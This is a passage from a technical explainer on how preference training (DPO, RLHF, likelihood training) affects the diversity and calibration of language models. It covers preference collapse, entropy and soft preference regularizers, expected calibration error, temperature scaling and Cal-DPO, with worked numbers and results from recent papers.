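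With likelihood training, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became less able to argue or choose the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects in the models Dierking and colleagues tested, and a weaker KL penalty made this loss of ability worse.

Most failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, not because they refused. Training them only to recognize the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left their default behavior mostly unchanged. A developer can therefore make a response less likely by default without removing the model's ability to produce it on request.

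For questions where the default answer should vary, Dierking and colleagues add a constraint to the usual objective. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training maximizes the penalized reward while keeping the model close to those shares. At the optimum, the constraint changes the total probability of each view but leaves the relative probabilities of responses within a view as RLHF would set them. In experiments, a practical version of the method improved the reward on one cultural dimension and, on another dimension, moved the mix of views closer to its target.

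## Calibration

For each view to appear as often as it should, the model must assign the right probabilities, not just rank the views correctly. Researchers call this calibration, but they use the word for three different properties. The table shows how far outranking and rejecting go toward achieving each one.

| Property | What it requires | What outranking ensures | What rejecting ensures |
|---|---|---|---|
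| Confidence calibration | Of the answers with a probability of .8, 80% are correct | The correct answer is more probable than the wrong one, by any factor | Wrong answers have almost no probability, which is accurate only if the model is almost never wrong |
| Preference matching | If 80% of people prefer one response to another, it appears four times as often | The majority's choice appears more often | A response marked as bad almost never appears, however many people like it |
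| Reward calibration | The reward implied by the model's probabilities equals the response's actual reward | Nothing, since the implied reward also depends on the reference model | A low reward for bad responses, unless the reference model already gave them almost no probability |

A model can rank responses correctly and still assign them badly wrong probabilities. In the four-response example, A, B, C and D start with probabilities of .40, .20, .30 and .10. Raising each to the tenth power and rescaling them to sum to one gives A .946, C .053 and B .001. Every pair keeps its order, so ranking accuracy is unchanged, but the two distributions can't both be calibrated.

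### A good ranking with a bad threshold

*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) describes a model that ranked candidates well but still accepted wrong ones. The study, which isn't about preference training, mostly used arithmetic problems to test Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of generating text. Asked for 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, Jev picked 639 from the options 642, 639, 644 and "none". On 100 such problems, it chose the right answer 99 times when the list included it, but chose "none" only 7 times when the right answer was missing.

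In another version, Jev judged each candidate separately as true or false. A correct candidate scored higher than a wrong one 98.5% of the time. But wrong candidates often scored above the acceptance threshold of .5, so Jev judged all three candidates correctly on only 88 of 200 lists. Raising the threshold to .74, a value chosen on separate problems, increased this to 176. Similarly, in the original version, choosing "none" whenever its probability reached .03 raised the correct uses of "none" from 7 to 79 and lost only two correct selections.

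Jev made no mistakes when Zhong and colleagues supplied the result of the calculation, so the threshold wasn't the whole problem. Adjusting a threshold also only helps systems that make decisions from scores. When a language model samples its responses, wrong probabilities directly affect what it writes.

### Preference collapse

At the DPO and RLHF optimum, the ratio of two responses' probabilities is their ratio under the reference model times the 1/β power of the odds that the first is preferred to the second. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is typically between 10 and 100.

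Suppose two responses have equal reference probabilities and 51% of raters prefer one of them. Preference matching would require a probability ratio of 1.04 to 1, but the optimum favours the preferred response by about 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 55 to 1 at β = 0.01. If 80% prefer it, the ratio at β = 0.1 is about a million to one instead of 4 to 1. The majority's choice outranks the other in each case, but in the last one the optimal model almost never produces the response that a fifth of the raters prefer.

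Slocum and colleagues predict that RLHF would also almost always pick one of two synonyms, even if people have no strong preference. Their formula supports this only for a small β. With a 51% preference, the favoured word would appear 98% of the time at β = 0.01 but only 60% of the time at β = 0.1.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) define preference collapse as a model virtually disregarding minority preferences. Unlike mode collapse in general, it is defined by disagreement among people. They attribute it to the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes one response 99 times as likely as another, but 80% of people prefer the other. Even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the trained model would still make the first response about 25 times as likely. In practice, when they sampled pairs of responses, the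 reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, perhaps because the two differed in length.

### The matching regularizer

To remove this bias, Xiao, Li and colleagues looked for a term that depends only on a response's own probability and makes the optimum match the raters' preferences. The requirement leads to a differential equation, whose solution is −log π(y | x), apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of this term is the entropy, so training maximizes

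average reward + entropy

The optimum gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)). The ratio of two responses' probabilities then equals the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. This optimum is the same as that of RLHF with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every response equal probability.

With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −1 for A, B, C and D, the matching probabilities are about .40, .40, .15 and .05. Matching therefore conflicts with rejecting, because the harmful D still appears in about one of every twenty responses. It does so because the rewards imply that 12% of raters would prefer D to A. Xiao, Li and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

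The result of matching also depends on how many responses there are of each kind. If one opinion has ten times as many acceptable phrasings as another, and all of them receive the same reward, that opinion gets ten times the total probability. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible text, and a reward model may not score them low enough to offset their number. When the researchers trained OPT 1.3B with the plain regularizer, the model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF, and it had difficulty generating natural sentences.

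Their practical version applies the entropy term only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. They compared how the trained model and the reward model split probability within pairs of responses. The KL divergence between the two splits fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT 1.3B. With the rewards scaled tenfold, Llama's best improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33.

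The Llama model was still far from matching the reward model. If the reward model rated two responses equally and the language model always chose the same one, the divergence would be only 0.69. Its average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, close to the longest in the experiments.

### Separate control of diversity

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two effects of the KL penalty. The penalty equals the cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes things the reference model finds improbable, minus the entropy, which is high when the outputs are varied. RLHF gives both the same weight β. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the entropy its own weight α:

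loss = −log σ( α × log(π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)) − β × log(π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

If a share p of raters prefers y⁺, the optimum is

π*(y⁺ | x) / π*(y⁻ | x) = [π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

The table uses β = 0.1. The middle columns assume equal reference probabilities.

| α | Ratio if 51% prefer y⁺ | Ratio if 80% prefer y⁺ | What remains of a 10:1 reference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
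| 0.1 (DPO) | 1.5 | 1,048,576 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1,024 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 4 | 1.3 |

For a given reward, increasing α raises the optimal probabilities to a power below one and rescales them, so the responses keep their order but the gaps between their probabilities shrink. Sampling at a higher temperature has a similar effect, but it flattens the distribution of each next token separately, which can change the order of whole responses, and the text soon becomes incoherent.

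Slocum and colleagues got the best results with settings between DPO's and full matching. On difficult grade-school mathematics problems, their method solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts, while DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Full matching also reproduces raters' mistakes. Raters disagree on 37% of HH-RLHF pairs, and much of this disagreement is probably random error, some of which is filtered out by favouring the majority. With only one vote per pair, the optimal ratio is infinite for every α, as it is for DPO, so matching depends on repeated votes or on how the network generalizes across similar pairs.

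### Fine-tuning on samples from the population

A developer who has examples of what people say can train on those examples directly instead of on comparisons. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether this gives a model the right amount of diversity. They measured the chance that two responses to the same prompt match, and divided the model's figure by the population's. A ratio above 1 means too little diversity, and a ratio below 1 means too much.

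Before fine-tuning, three of four small Gemma and Qwen models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on questions from three large surveys. After training on enough survey responses, all four came close to 1. On solutions to programming problems, measured by structural similarity, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1 from both sides. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore correct too much diversity as well as too little.

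The paper also proves that the two chances differ by at most the square root of KL(target ‖ model), the divergence that likelihood training reduces. A small difference doesn't guarantee a small divergence, though. If 80% of people answer "yes" and the model answers "no" 80% of the time, two people's answers match 68% of the time, as do two of the model's answers, so the ratio is a perfect 1. For long responses, the bound is also uninformative if the divergence exceeds one, since two chances can't differ by more than one.

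### Confidence after preference training

The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. A model that is always 95% confident and right 75% of the time has an error of 0.20.

The exponent 1/β that causes preference collapse can also cause overconfidence. Suppose a model can't tell a group of two-option questions apart, and option A is correct for 70% of them. Likelihood training on the correct answers would, at its optimum, give A a probability of 70%. In DPO, if the correct answer is always the preferred one, the same data amount to a 70% preference for A. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the DPO optimum favours A by about 4,800 to 1, so the model gives A a probability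 of 99.98% even though A is correct only 70% of the time.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the methods on the same data. They trained Qwen3 4B on seven benchmarks. They measured its confidence by the probabilities of the answer options or, for open questions, by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The last column in the table, AUROC, is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

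| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | .163 | .806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | .034 | .879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | .135 | .809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | .117 | .785 |

DPO reduced the calibration error while making confidence a worse guide to which answers were correct. Xie and colleagues attribute the smaller error to higher accuracy. Higher accuracy can explain at most 3.1 points of the 4.6-point fall, so DPO must have changed the confidence as well. They write in their summary that DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable, but only DPO's AUROC fell. The released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO does to a well-calibrated model.

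In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its errors when checking its answers. After two versions of DPO, it flagged 44.7% and 46.3%. Some of this drop may come from higher accuracy, because the errors that remain could be the hardest to spot.

Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree doesn't avoid the problem. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B Instruct. For about 12% of its false answers on SQuAD, a reading test, all ten were identical. Training the model with DPO to prefer lists of differently worded answers over repetitive lists made its errors easier to detect, raising AUROC on SQuAD from .705 to .759. The same method slightly lowered AUROC for Mistral 7B, from .708 to .698.

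### Restoring confidence

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number chosen using a separate set of questions. It can't change which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared it with likelihood training on the correct letters of 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

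| Model | Error after preference training | Error after temperature scaling | Error after likelihood training | Accuracy before / after likelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 62.3% / 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 43.4% / 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 62.1% / 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 63.3% / 65.1% |

Xiao, Hou and colleagues picked these four models because they were poorly calibrated. The official Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration, so the first column isn't typical of all released models. Likelihood training also had less of an advantage than it appears to have in the table. On questions from a different benchmark, temperature scaling did about as well as likelihood training or better for two of the four models. On the original benchmarks, it did better for all four when the measure covered the probability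 of every option instead of only the chosen one.

A model with better calibration is easier to control. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3 4B look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from .1 to .9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most confidence values were close to zero or one. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of .7, the model got 95% of the possible accuracy gain while looking up documents for 58% of questions. But the fine-tuning data covered the same benchmarks as the tests, and calibration may be worse elsewhere.

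Preference training can itself improve calibration if the pairs target confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) runs DPO on pairs of responses that make the same claims but differ in the confidence they state and their reasoning about it, with the corrected version preferred. Learning to favour that version helps because it states the right confidence. *TUR-DPO* (2026) instead gives less weight to uncertain pairs. Its calibration error was lower than DPO's at every level of confidence, and the improvement was largest where confidence was highest. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) optimizes the calibration settings together with the model instead of adjusting them afterwards.

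### Cal-DPO and the scale of rewards

DPO determines only the difference between two implied rewards, so a reward of 2 does not indicate whether a response is good. Implied rewards are also poorly calibrated for responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, call the implied reward calibrated if log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) equals r(x, y) / β. Since preference data contain no actual rewards, they assign ½ to every preferred response and −½ to every dispreferred one. With m as the margin, the loss is

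Cal-DPO loss = −log σ(m) + (log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − 1/(2β))² + (log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) + 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, the squared terms pull the probability of y⁺ toward 148 times its value under the reference model, and that of y⁻ toward 1/148 of its value. Cal-DPO thus protects the preferred response from losing probability and limits how far the other falls, so it is a mild form of rejecting the loser. In the experiments, the implied reward of preferred responses kept rising under Cal-DPO but fell below zero under DPO.

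Cal-DPO fixes the scale of the rewards without measuring it, assuming a difference of 1, or a 73% preference, for every pair, whether y⁻ is harmful or almost as good as y⁺. The targets can also be unreachable for a short response, since one with a reference probability of .40, like A, can become at most 2.5 times as probable.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. It solved 28.1% of GSM8K problems before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. SLiC reached 33.7% and CPO 33.1% without reward calibration, so fixing the scale of the rewards may account for little of the gain over DPO. Cal-DPO had a clearer lead on IFEval, where it scored 21.7 and the next-best method scored 13.3. These benchmarks measure the quality of the model's answers, but they don't test whether equal implied rewards indicate equally good responses.
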